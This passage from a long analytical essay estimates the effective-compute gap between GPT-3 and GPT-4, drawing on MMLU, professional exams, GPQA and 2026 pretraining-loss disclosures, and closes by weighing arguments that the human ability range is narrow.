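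The uncertainty about methods spans nearly 5 OOMs, so the disputed details of GPT-4's training run matter much less. Changing the leaked compute figure by a factor of two moves every row by 0.3 OOMs. The dates matter about as much. OpenAI settled each recipe some time before publishing it, and if the two recipes were half a year closer together than the announcements, the central estimate would drop by 0.4 OOMs.

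I wouldn't give all the rows equal weight. A gain of 1× can't be right for a period that includes Chinchilla, and 50× a year would mean that methods improved more than 50,000-fold between the two models. MMLU scores support the lower half of the table. Across the combined Llama families, going from GPT-3's score to GPT-4's takes a little under 3 OOMs of compute. That leaves about one OOM for better methods, or 2.3× a year. This estimate assumes that extra compute would have helped GPT-3's recipe about as much as it helped Meta's, which is generous to GPT-3.

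The effective compute gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 depends on what "GPT-3's recipe" includes. If it includes the 300 billion training tokens, extra compute can only make the model larger, and the scaling law's data term, B / D^β, stays at 0.25 with DeepMind's published constants. With the leaked size and data figures for GPT-4, the size and data terms together come to about 0.14. On this strict reading, no amount of compute would have taken GPT-3's recipe to GPT-4's level, so the gap is infinite. All the finite estimates implicitly allow the older recipe to use more text as it scales up.

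### The falling cost of GPT-4's score

Better methods also reduce the training compute needed to reach a given score. In 2023, GPT-4 used the least compute of any model with known compute that reached 86.4% on MMLU. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 87.1% for the base version of its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In 2025, Kimi K2 needed slightly less compute than V3.

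| Year | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score | Share of GPT-4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 86.4% | 1 |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (base) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 87.1% | about 1/6 |
| 2025 | Kimi K2 (base) | 3.0 × 10^24 | 87.8% | 1/7 |
| 2026 | Sarvam-105B | roughly 0.6–1.2 × 10^24 | 90.6% | 1/35 to 1/18 |

The compute range in the last row is a guess. It assumes that Sarvam-105B, which has about 10 billion active parameters, trained on 10 to 20 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a model of its generation. Its score may also come from easier test conditions than the other three scores, which used five worked examples. If the row is roughly right, a model with two to four times GPT-3's compute now beats GPT-4 on this exam, and better methods could make up most of the 2023 gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

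The compute needed to match GPT-4's score fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year up to Kimi K2, or 2.6 to 3.3 a year if Sarvam-105B is included. Both rates are well below the Rosetta Stone paper's central estimate of 6. The table probably understates progress because these developers were trying to build the best model they could afford, rather than to reach 86.4% with as little compute as possible. Some other model whose training compute was never disclosed may also have reached the score with less.

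Two practices bias the comparison the other way. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, whose compute is left out of the count. The Rosetta Stone paper excludes distilled models from its efficiency estimates for that reason. Training on text that imitates exam questions can raise a model's MMLU score without making it better at much else.

### Pretraining loss in 2026

Rates of progress estimated from the past are useful only if they hold steady, and in November 2026 OpenAI published evidence that they may not. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which have only been pre-trained. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use the measure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards.

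Log-perplexity is another name for the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, finds the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Averaging this value over every token in the test text gives the log-perplexity.

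OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed set of its own code that it had held out of training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model 0.732, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At these losses, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%.

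Loss fell unevenly. Cotra and Denain (2026), of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from 4 to 10, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

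Steady growth in effective compute wouldn't produce this shape. Under the power law that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%, so the curve would flatten slightly over time. If that law held for OpenAI's code, starting from a loss of 0.9, the early pace would correspond to only 0.2 OOMs of effective compute a year and the later pace to about 1.7. The law comes from different text and leaves out the floor on loss, so neither figure is very reliable. Still, 0.2 is strangely low, because physical compute budgets in the field had been doubling about every six months, which is 0.6 OOMs a year before counting better methods.

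So the early years may need explaining as much as 2026 does. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research to a large stock of unused compute. If so, the break is one company catching up, and its pace should ease once the backlog is gone. Some of the break could also be measurement error. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that the held-out data set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores. He doubts that artifacts explain the whole pattern, and a drop from 0.91 to 0.76 seems large for measurement error alone.

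Raschka regrets that OpenAI's chart doesn't give the training FLOP, without which we can't tell how much of the drop came from compute. Anthropic has disclosed more. According to 机器之心, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less. That is under five times GPT-4's compute, or less than 0.7 OOMs more, so these models are closer to GPT-4 in physical compute than GPT-4 is to GPT-3. Anyone who had treated the 1.8 OOMs between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023 as a standard unit of progress would have expected far less from them.

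Anthropic's own loss curve also steepened in 2026, though less sharply than OpenAI's. It fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for the Claude Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025, and then to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. (The two companies test on different text, so their figures can't be compared directly.)

One reason to measure the distance between two levels of ability in FLOP rather than loss is that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score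 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them, at 0.876, but scores only 137.

Open-weight models can also be checked when their loss figures aren't public. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among open reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, capabilities still rise about half as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

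The broad capability indices compiled by Epoch AI and METR show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. In a note that Techkoll summarises, METR researchers hypothesise that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written reasoning, and that progress in this skill can raise test scores while loss barely moves.

Very little of this affects the comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Their MMLU scores involve no written reasoning, and OpenAI trained both models before reinforcement learning on reasoning became a major source of progress. But the effective compute distances between them assume a constant rate of improvement, which becomes a problem when someone projects them to later models. If OpenAI's data are even roughly right, a rate that fitted 2022 to 2025 was wrong by a factor of several within months of February 2026.

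## The same distance on exams with better human data

Unlike MMLU, admissions and licensing exams have records of how large numbers of human candidates scored. With these records, one can measure the distance between two models in standard deviations of test-takers instead of percentage points, and place the median and 95th-percentile candidates on the same scale. But few models with known training compute have taken these exams. The best source is still OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which gives percentiles for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on about two dozen exams and contests.

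### Percentiles and standard deviations

A percentile is the share of test-takers whom a score beats. Percentile points are an uneven unit, because most people score near the middle and few score near the edges. Going from the 89th to the 99th percentile takes more than four times as large an improvement as going from the 50th to the 60th. The standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, avoids this problem. If scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the conversion is

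z = Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the percentile, z is the number of SDs above the average, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. The 50th percentile is at 0 SDs, the 84th at 1, the 95th at 1.64 and the 98th at about 2.

On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-3.5 scored 149, around the 40th percentile, or 0.25 SDs below the average. GPT-4 scored 161 without image input, around the 83rd percentile, or 0.95 SDs above the average. GPT-4 scored 1.2 SDs higher than GPT-3.5.

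OpenAI simulated each exam from publicly available papers, including the essay questions, and graded the answers by the exam's own rules. A minority of the questions had appeared in the training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without them and reported the lower score.

### One SD per order of magnitude

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt used these percentiles to estimate how much a model improves, relative to people, with each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute. He wanted the rate for a projection beyond human level, but it also applies within the human range. He compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 without vision, since GPT-3.5 couldn't process images either.

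The last column of the table extends his calculation. The median and 95th-percentile candidates are 1.64 SDs apart. If GPT-4 gained 1.2 SDs over GPT-3.5 with 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, then at that rate a gain of 1.64 SDs takes 1.4 to 2.1 OOMs.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile (no images) | Gain in SDs | OOMs from median to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 40th | 83rd | 1.2 | 1.4–2.1 |
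| SAT, reading and mathematics | 87th and 70th | 93rd and 89th | 0.5 (average) | 3.3–4.9 |
| GRE Quantitative | 25th | 62nd | 1.0 | 1.6–2.5 |
| GRE Verbal | 63rd | 96th | 1.4 | 1.2–1.8 |
| AP Calculus BC | 0–7th | 43rd–59th | 1.9 | 0.9–1.3 |

The five gains average 1.2 SDs. Dividing by 1 to 1.5 OOMs gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM, which Greenblatt rounds to about 1. At 1 SD per OOM, the median and the 95th percentile are 1.6 OOMs apart.

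The distance on MMLU is similar but slightly longer. MMLU's expert estimate uses 95th-percentile scores where they exist. An average test-taker would score perhaps 65%. At the rate Llama 3's scores rise with compute, going from 65% to the expert level takes 1.8 OOMs if experts score 85%, and 2.5 if they score 89.8%. The Llama 3 models share a single training recipe and their scores cover most of that range, so the result is close to a distance in effective compute.

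The agreement is less reassuring because the 1 to 1.5 OOMs is an estimate rather than a measurement. Greenblatt relies on an estimate that GPT-3.5 took about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, and notes that OpenAI charged roughly 20 times less per token for GPT-3.5. As a rough check, their MMLU scores of 70.0% and 86.4% are 1.1 logits apart. His range falls between the 0.8 OOMs this gap implies at the slope of the line through GPT-3 and GPT-4 and the 1.6 OOMs it implies at Llama 3's slope.

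The choice of exams matters more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored around the 54th percentile on GRE Writing and in the same bands on the two AP English exams, so GPT-4 showed no measurable gain on any of the three. On the semifinal of the US biology olympiad, GPT-3.5 was around the 32nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 99th or higher, a gain of at least 2.8 SDs. An average over a different handful of exams could easily have been half or twice as large as Greenblatt's.

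The olympiad is also the only exam on OpenAI's list where GPT-3.5 clearly scored below the median and GPT-4 clearly scored above the 95th percentile. Going from the median to the 95th percentile on that exam therefore took less than the difference in compute between the two models. On most of the other exams, the last part of the distance to the 95th percentile is extrapolated. GPT-4 without images was still 0.7 SDs below that mark on the LSAT and 1.3 SDs below it on GRE Quantitative.

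The method works poorly on AP exams because they report only five grades. GPT-3.5 got a 1 in calculus, a grade that covers everyone up to the 7th percentile. The midpoints of the two models' bands give a gain of about 1.8 SDs, close to Greenblatt's 1.9. But given the width of the bands, the gain could be anything from 1.3 SDs up, with no upper limit because a normal distribution has no lowest score.

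The size of an SD also depends on who takes the exam. Most LSAT candidates have finished or nearly finished a degree, so their abilities vary less than those of a random sample of adults, and 1 SD among them is a smaller difference. Greenblatt admits to mixing SDs within particular professions with SDs from tests that a wide range of people take, such as the SAT, though he doesn't expect this to change the result much compared with the other sources of error.

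### Other ways to estimate the rate

Greenblatt also looked at OpenAI's reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. He estimates that o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the one before by about 1 SD, both in contests on the programming site Codeforces and on a mathematics qualifying exam for strong high-school students. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) puts o1-preview at the 62nd percentile of Codeforces competitors and o1 at the 89th, a gain of 0.9 SDs. OpenAI has described o3 as using ten times o1's compute, and Greenblatt guesses that the increase in compute from o1-preview to o1 was similar.

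This supports the figure of 1 SD per OOM, but the tenfold increases here are in reinforcement learning compute, while the training compute for GPT-3 and GPT-4 was spent almost entirely on predicting text. A tenfold increase in the smaller of these two kinds of compute may raise the total only slightly, so plotting both results on the same axis would require more information than OpenAI has released.

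Two other comparisons suggest much faster progress. One uses human brain size. People whose brains are 1 SD larger than average (about 12% by volume) score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in brain volume equals about 20 successive increases of 12%, since 1.12^20 is nearly 10. If training compute is proportional to brain volume, each OOM of compute would add about 6 SDs, and going from the median to the 95th percentile would take about a quarter of an OOM.

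Greenblatt gives several reasons to expect less. Developers who scale up a model efficiently increase the model and its training data together, so ten times the compute trains a model only about three times as large. That halves the estimate to 3 SDs. Larger brains may also have more connections per neuron, in which case they differ in "compute" by more than their volume suggests. The correlation between brain size and IQ may also have other causes, such as ageing, which shrinks the brain and lowers test scores. His overall range is 2 to 6 SDs per OOM. The calculation deserves little weight here, because it extrapolates to a tenfold difference in brain size from a correlation observed among people whose brains differ by perhaps a third.

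The other comparison is with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's system for the game Go. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from about 2,400, roughly the level of the 1,000th best human player, to about 4,000, somewhat above the best. It gained around 1.9 SDs with slightly under three times the compute, or about 4 SDs per OOM. But checkpoints from a single run can exaggerate the speed of progress. Performance often improves quickly in the last part of a run as the training settings wind down, and a model of a given size isn't the most efficient choice for every compute budget. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero apparently needed more compute to reach the same two ratings. Greenblatt settles on 2 to 4 SDs per OOM, and thinks the rate might be closer to 1 if the system didn't search through possible moves during play.

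Greenblatt puts the most weight on the record of language models and adopts 1.2 SDs per OOM, with "huge error bars". He is unsure that SDs are the right unit, and suggests as an alternative that each OOM improves a model's rank within a profession by a factor of 20, for instance from the 1,000th best engineer to the 50th. In both versions, the same OOM also allows three times as many copies of the model, each running 1.25 times as fast. Between the top 5% and the top quarter of a percent, the two units give almost the same answer. Further up, SDs imply faster progress than ranks do, which Greenblatt suspects is too fast for the very top of the human range. His rank rule applies only to roughly the top quarter of a profession, so it can't replace SDs for measuring the distance from the median.

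### The bar exam and the choice of comparison group

The US bar exam for lawyers shows how much a percentile depends on which test-takers are used for comparison. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, around the 90th percentile, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th. That is a gain of 2.6 SDs, more than twice Greenblatt's average.

*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that OpenAI had not documented a source for the 90th percentile figure. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The figure matches an unofficial conversion chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most February candidates have already failed the exam in July. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating it. The median score is about 264 in February, compared with about 282 in July.

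The same score of 298 is much less impressive against other groups. On the Illinois chart for July, it falls at about the 68th percentile. For people taking the exam for the first time, Martínez assumed a normal distribution and worked out its average from official data and its spread from New York's pass rate. GPT-4 came out at the 62nd percentile. Among those who passed, and so could become lawyers, it was at the 45th. (The paper's abstract gives 48th.)

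| Comparison group | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile | Gain in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate | 10th | 90th | 2.6 |
| July test-takers in Illinois | 1st | 68th | 2.8 |
| First-time test-takers | 2nd | 62nd | 2.4 |
| People who passed | 0th | 45th | cannot be calculated |

Martínez's correction lowers both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 relative to human candidates, so the distance between the two models hardly changes. Their scores are 85 points apart regardless of the comparison group, and the SD among first-time candidates is about 35 points, so 1 to 1.5 OOMs of effective compute corresponded to about 2.4 SDs on this exam. At that rate, going from the median to the 95th percentile would take only 0.7 to 1 OOM.

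The correction changes which human levels GPT-4 had reached. By OpenAI's figure, GPT-4 was within 0.4 SDs of the 95th percentile and had covered most of the distance from average to expert. Compared with first-time candidates, it was 1.3 SDs below the 95th percentile, a gap that would take another 0.6 to 0.8 OOMs to close at the bar exam's rate and 1.3 OOMs at Greenblatt's. If the expert level is defined as the typical newly qualified lawyer, GPT-4 had not quite reached it.

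The score itself is also open to dispute. Half of the marks are for essays, and the lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays had neither the official grading guidelines nor the training that bar examiners receive. They compared the essays with model answers from Maryland whose marks are unknown. The reported scores put GPT-4 at the 79th percentile of first-time candidates on the multiple-choice half and the 42nd on the essays. Exams such as MMLU contain only multiple-choice questions, the type on which GPT-4 did better.

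Martínez also reran the multiple-choice half. With the original instructions, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, almost the same as in the original test. It got 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when given carefully written instructions and worked examples. The lower score is at the 64th percentile of first-time candidates and the higher one at the 87th, a difference of 0.8 SDs. At Greenblatt's rate, a sixfold increase in effective compute would produce about the same gain.

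### GPQA: measured experts and non-experts

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) comes closest to fixing MMLU's main defect, because its designers tested both specialists and non-specialists. Samuel Bowman, who led the study in which attentive non-specialists scored 57.2% on MMLU, also helped design GPQA. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the design. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions that they hoped a web search wouldn't answer. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, after spending more than half an hour per question on average with unrestricted web access. Specialists who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified afterwards.

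Nobody knows whether MMLU's crowdworkers could look things up. GPQA's non-experts could, and they still barely beat guessing. Their chance-corrected score is 0.12, almost the same as the 0.13 of MMLU's crowdworkers, although they were far better qualified and worked much harder. GPQA's experts, who were specialists answering questions in their own field, have a corrected score between 0.53 and 0.65, compared with 0.86 for MMLU's hypothetical committee.

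Developers usually report results on a subset called GPQA Diamond, whose human scores are harder to interpret. The designers kept the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Strictly applied, this rule would give the experts 100%, so it must have had exceptions. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) gives their score on the subset as 81.3%. Because the designers chose questions these experts had done well on, a new group should score lower. When OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs in 2024, they scored just under 70%, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. This is the better estimate of what a specialist knows, although OpenAI hasn't published how many people took part.

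The lower level on Diamond is harder to establish. The original non-experts must have scored below 34% on it, since the designers selected questions that most of them had missed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new group, paid participants with experience of checking AI output, averaged 38.3% on 88 Diamond questions. They could use the web and AI tools, provided they didn't rely on AI alone, and they spent about three minutes on each task. The correct answer was always the first option. Xu and colleagues doubt that this affected the results much, and participants who saw a mixture of tasks may not have noticed, but people who pick the first option when unsure would have gained from it. The model GPT-5-mini scored 68.2% on the same questions, so participants who copied a good chatbot's answers would have done far better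 than this group.

Some sources mix up the two sets of human scores. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from a benchmarking firm, applies the full exam's scores of 65% and 34% to the Diamond subset. A reader who uses 65% as the expert threshold on Diamond will conclude that models reached expert level earlier than they did.

### When models crossed the levels

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the exam came out, a few points above the skilled non-experts and about level with Xu's participants. On MMLU, it was 3.4 points below the expert estimate. The same training compute had therefore taken GPT-4 almost all the way from layperson to expert on MMLU, but only a little of the way on GPQA.

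| Model or group | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts with web access (full GPQA) | | 34% |
| Paid participants with web and AI tools | | 38.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 50.6% |
| PhD experts recruited by OpenAI | | just under 70% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 73.3% |
| o1 | 2024 | 77.3% |
| Original experts on Diamond | | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 2025 | 86.4% |
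| o3, as announced | 2024 | 87.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 96.3% |

In September 2024, 18 months after announcing GPT-4, OpenAI described o1 as the first model to beat its PhD experts. Three months later, it announced o3 with a score of 87.7%, above the original experts' higher score of 81.3%. *VeRA* (2026) lists several later models that also passed 81.3%, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 82.1% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 86.7%. The exam has only 198 questions, so luck can move a score by about three points, and a model at 82% has matched the original experts but not clearly beaten them. By September 2026, the testing company Vals AI had stopped running the exam on new models because the leaders were above 95% (*GPQA Diamond*), and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated".

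The jump from GPT-4o to o1 makes this distance hard to measure in training compute. It spans 1.5 logits, about 1.1 of which fall within the 2.4-logit gap between skilled non-experts (34%) and recruited experts (70%). The pretraining losses that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan cites for the two models are almost the same, which suggests that little or none of the improvement came from more pretraining. OpenAI attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning and to the time the model spends thinking before it answers, and reports that scores on a mathematics exam rose steadily with the logarithm of each.

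Reinforcement learning is part of training, so its compute would belong on the axis if OpenAI disclosed the amount. The compute a model uses to think while answering does not belong there. A model of GPT-4's reported size, with 277 billion active parameters, would use about 5.5 × 10^15 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens of working, at two operations per active parameter for each token. For all 198 Diamond questions, that comes to about 10^18 FLOP, or a twenty-millionth of GPT-4's training compute. Adding this to the training total would make no visible difference on a chart, though the thinking can make a large difference to the score.

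*VeRA*'s results give an idea of how large the effect of thinking time is. GPT-5.1 scored 86.4% at its high reasoning setting, and the version for ordinary chat scored 69.9%. The two versions may also differ in training, so the 16.5-point gap can't be attributed to thinking time alone. It happens to be nearly the same as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on MMLU, which took about an order of magnitude more effective compute.

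More computation at answering time doesn't always help much. When OpenAI had GPT-4o answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose only from 50.6% to 56.1%. o1 gained less than a point from the same method. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* finds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about six times as many tokens as o1 for a similar score.

That study also argues that conventional models are closer to reasoning models than they look, because at least one of a conventional model's five attempts at a Diamond question is usually right. This is weak evidence on a four-option exam, because five random guesses include the correct option 76% of the time, which is about what o1 scored with a single attempt.

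o1's scores also varied widely by subject, from 92.8% in physics to 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. More than half of its overall gain over GPT-4o came from physics. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* suggests that physics questions often break down into several simple mathematical steps, which written reasoning helps with, while biology and chemistry depend more on knowledge. Separate scores for OpenAI's physicists, chemists and biologists would be needed to tell whether o1 outscored each group.

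Later models outscored the recruited experts without a dedicated reasoning mode. In *VeRA*'s results, the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 scored 73.5%, compared with 39% for GPT-4. If it took about as much pretraining as the original Kimi K2, it used a seventh of GPT-4's training compute. On that estimate, the model at expert level used less physical compute than the one at non-expert level. Almost all of the improvement came from things the FLOP count doesn't measure, namely a training recipe more than two years newer and further training to solve problems.

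Estimating the distance in effective compute would require a family of models trained with one recipe and scoring on both sides of the human range. The closest available evidence is the curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted to open-weight models, which reaches 42.4% on GPQA at 10^24 FLOP, between the two human levels. If GPQA scores rose with compute at the rates observed on MMLU, going from 34% to 70%, a gain of 2.4 logits, would take 1.7 OOMs at the slope from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 3.5 at Llama 3's slope. Reaching the original experts' 81.3% would take 2.2 and 4.5 OOMs. There is no particular reason for the rates to be the same on both exams, but the calculation shows that better human data would remove only part of the uncertainty, since switching between the two expert groups moves the estimate by 0.5 to 1 OOM, while using Llama 3's slope instead of the GPT slope roughly doubles it.

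### MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam

Two newer exams leave more room above the average expert's score or below the weakest model's. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 fields, with ten options each, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Guessing earns 10%, so luck affects small models' scores less, and the lower part of the curve should be easier to trace than on MMLU.

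MMLU's human scores can't mark the human levels on the MMLU-Pro curve. MMLU-Pro added answer options and used models to screen out easy questions, and experts reviewed the result. Questions that models found easy may have been hard for people, and the reverse, so the screening lowers models' scores relative to humans' by an unknown amount. Even if the crowdworkers' 34.5% were rescaled for ten options, it would describe a different set of questions. MMLU-Pro can improve the estimate of how fast scores rise with compute, but placing laypeople and experts on its curve requires testing them on the new questions.

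Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard academic questions, has the opposite problem at the lower end, because laypeople know almost none of the answers and a model needs to know very little to outscore them. The laypeople Xu and colleagues tested averaged 9.5% on 88 questions, under the same conditions as on GPQA, while GPT-5-mini scored 19.3%. Some of the questions are multiple-choice and others require a written answer, so lucky guesses could account for much of the laypeople's score. The exam also covers so many specialities that its expert level would have to be another composite, with a different specialist for each field, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues imagined for MMLU.

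## Whether the human range is narrow

Language models went from just above the score of MMLU's crowdworkers to just below its expert estimate in under three years. An argument made long before GPT-3 holds that all human minds are close in ability, so a machine that matches the least able people will soon overtake the most able. This seems to predict the fast crossing, but the speed makes the exam results look like a fuller test of the argument than they are.

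### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. His essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) contrasts two drawings. The first shows intelligence as it looks in everyday life, on a line from the village idiot to Einstein. In the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left end of a line that continues far to the right. Yudkowsky puts the idiot and Einstein close together because they have the same brain parts and differ at most by minor genetic adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain is much further from either. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed when he saw the second drawing at a conference in 2006, and told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far to the right.

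According to Brundage's (2015) summary in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that the gap between the idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Bostrom makes the comparison when discussing how hard it would be to make an AI more intelligent. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a 2014 online reading group discussion of the book, objects that the comparison adds little to his argument there. In the commenter's view, it explains how observers might overlook fast progress in a system that still seems stupid, but gives no reason to expect fast progress.

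Neither drawing has a time axis, but the blogger Scott Alexander added dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). Someone who thinks the steps are equal might expect AI to reach mouse level in 2020, chimpanzee level in 2030, an average person's level in 2040 and Einstein's in 2050. Alexander wrote that if Yudkowsky is right, AI could reach the average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

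That conclusion assumes that human brains are nearly alike, that small differences between them produce the whole range of human ability, and that AI advances steadily along the same underlying scale. Without these assumptions, two brains could have similar designs, yet engineers could still need a lot of work to take AI from one's level of ability to the other's.

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the history of AI progress, accepts that human brains are nearly identical but doubts that this makes the range easy to cross. In a passage that Alexander quotes, she points out that each generation adds harmful mutations to the genome, so people will differ in ability however hard it is to improve a brain. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would make it better. On this view, the idiot's brain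 could be Einstein's with more defects, and an engineer would learn very little from comparing them.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

People who call the human range narrow may mean that it is small compared with the space of possible minds, that AI can cross it with little extra compute, or that AI will cross it quickly. One of these can be true while the others are false.

The claim in Yudkowsky's essay is about possible minds, and exams can't test it. A score can't go above 100%, so a mind slightly better than the best expert and one vastly better would get about the same mark.

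The claim about compute is partly testable. On the curve through GPT-3 and GPT-4, crowdworkers and experts are 2.7 OOMs apart, and the Llama fits give gaps from 2.4 to 5.4 OOMs. Whether that is small depends on what it is compared with and on the kind of scale. Alexander illustrates the problem with the encephalization quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size, which is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger as a ratio (5 times against 3), but the gap between chimpanzees and people is larger in absolute terms (5 points against 2). OOMs measure ratios, which is convenient for other reasons but isn't the only defensible choice.

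How long models take to cross the human range depends on how fast developers increase compute and improve their methods. OpenAI used 67 times as much training compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, which is equivalent to doubling it every five and a half months. At roughly the pace of Moore's law, with compute doubling every two years, the same increase would have taken 12 years.

### How long the crossings took

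GPT-3 and GPT-4 appeared 2.8 years apart, and the gap between their scores is about three-quarters of the gap between the crowdworkers' score and the expert estimate. At the same pace along the logistic curve, models would have taken about four years to cover the whole range. The better human scores give a shorter time. GPT-3 scored below Bowman's attentive non-specialists in May 2020, Chinchilla scored above them by March 2022, and GPT-4 scored at about the corrected expert level in March 2023. If GPT-4 marks the upper end, models took between one and 2.8 years to go from the non-specialist level to the expert level.

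Computers took far longer to cross the human range in most games. AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, estimates that AI took about 49 years to go from beginner to top level in chess (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020) and more than 30 in Go (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). Its estimates are about 38 years for English draughts (*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*) and about 21 for StarCraft, a strategy video game (Korzekwa, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*). In image recognition, by contrast, programs went from untrained to trained human level in three years (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*).

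| Task | First attempt to lower human level | Lower to upper human level | What the upper level is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years | better than the best player |
| Draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years | close to the world champion |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years | better than the best player |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 21 years | a strong professional |
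| ImageNet | over 14 years | 3 years | one trained annotator |
| MMLU | unknown | 2.8 years, for three-quarters of the range | estimate for top exam candidates |

The first column fits Yudkowsky's drawing as poorly as the second. In chess and StarCraft, programs spent almost no time below the human range, but they should have spent most of their time there if that range were a short section near the top of a long scale. Alexander suggests this may be because the worst human players play chess about as badly as anyone can. Beginners at a game start near the bottom of the scale, as MMLU's crowdworkers do with a chance-corrected score of 0.13. On such tasks, a machine has hardly any room to show progress below the human range.

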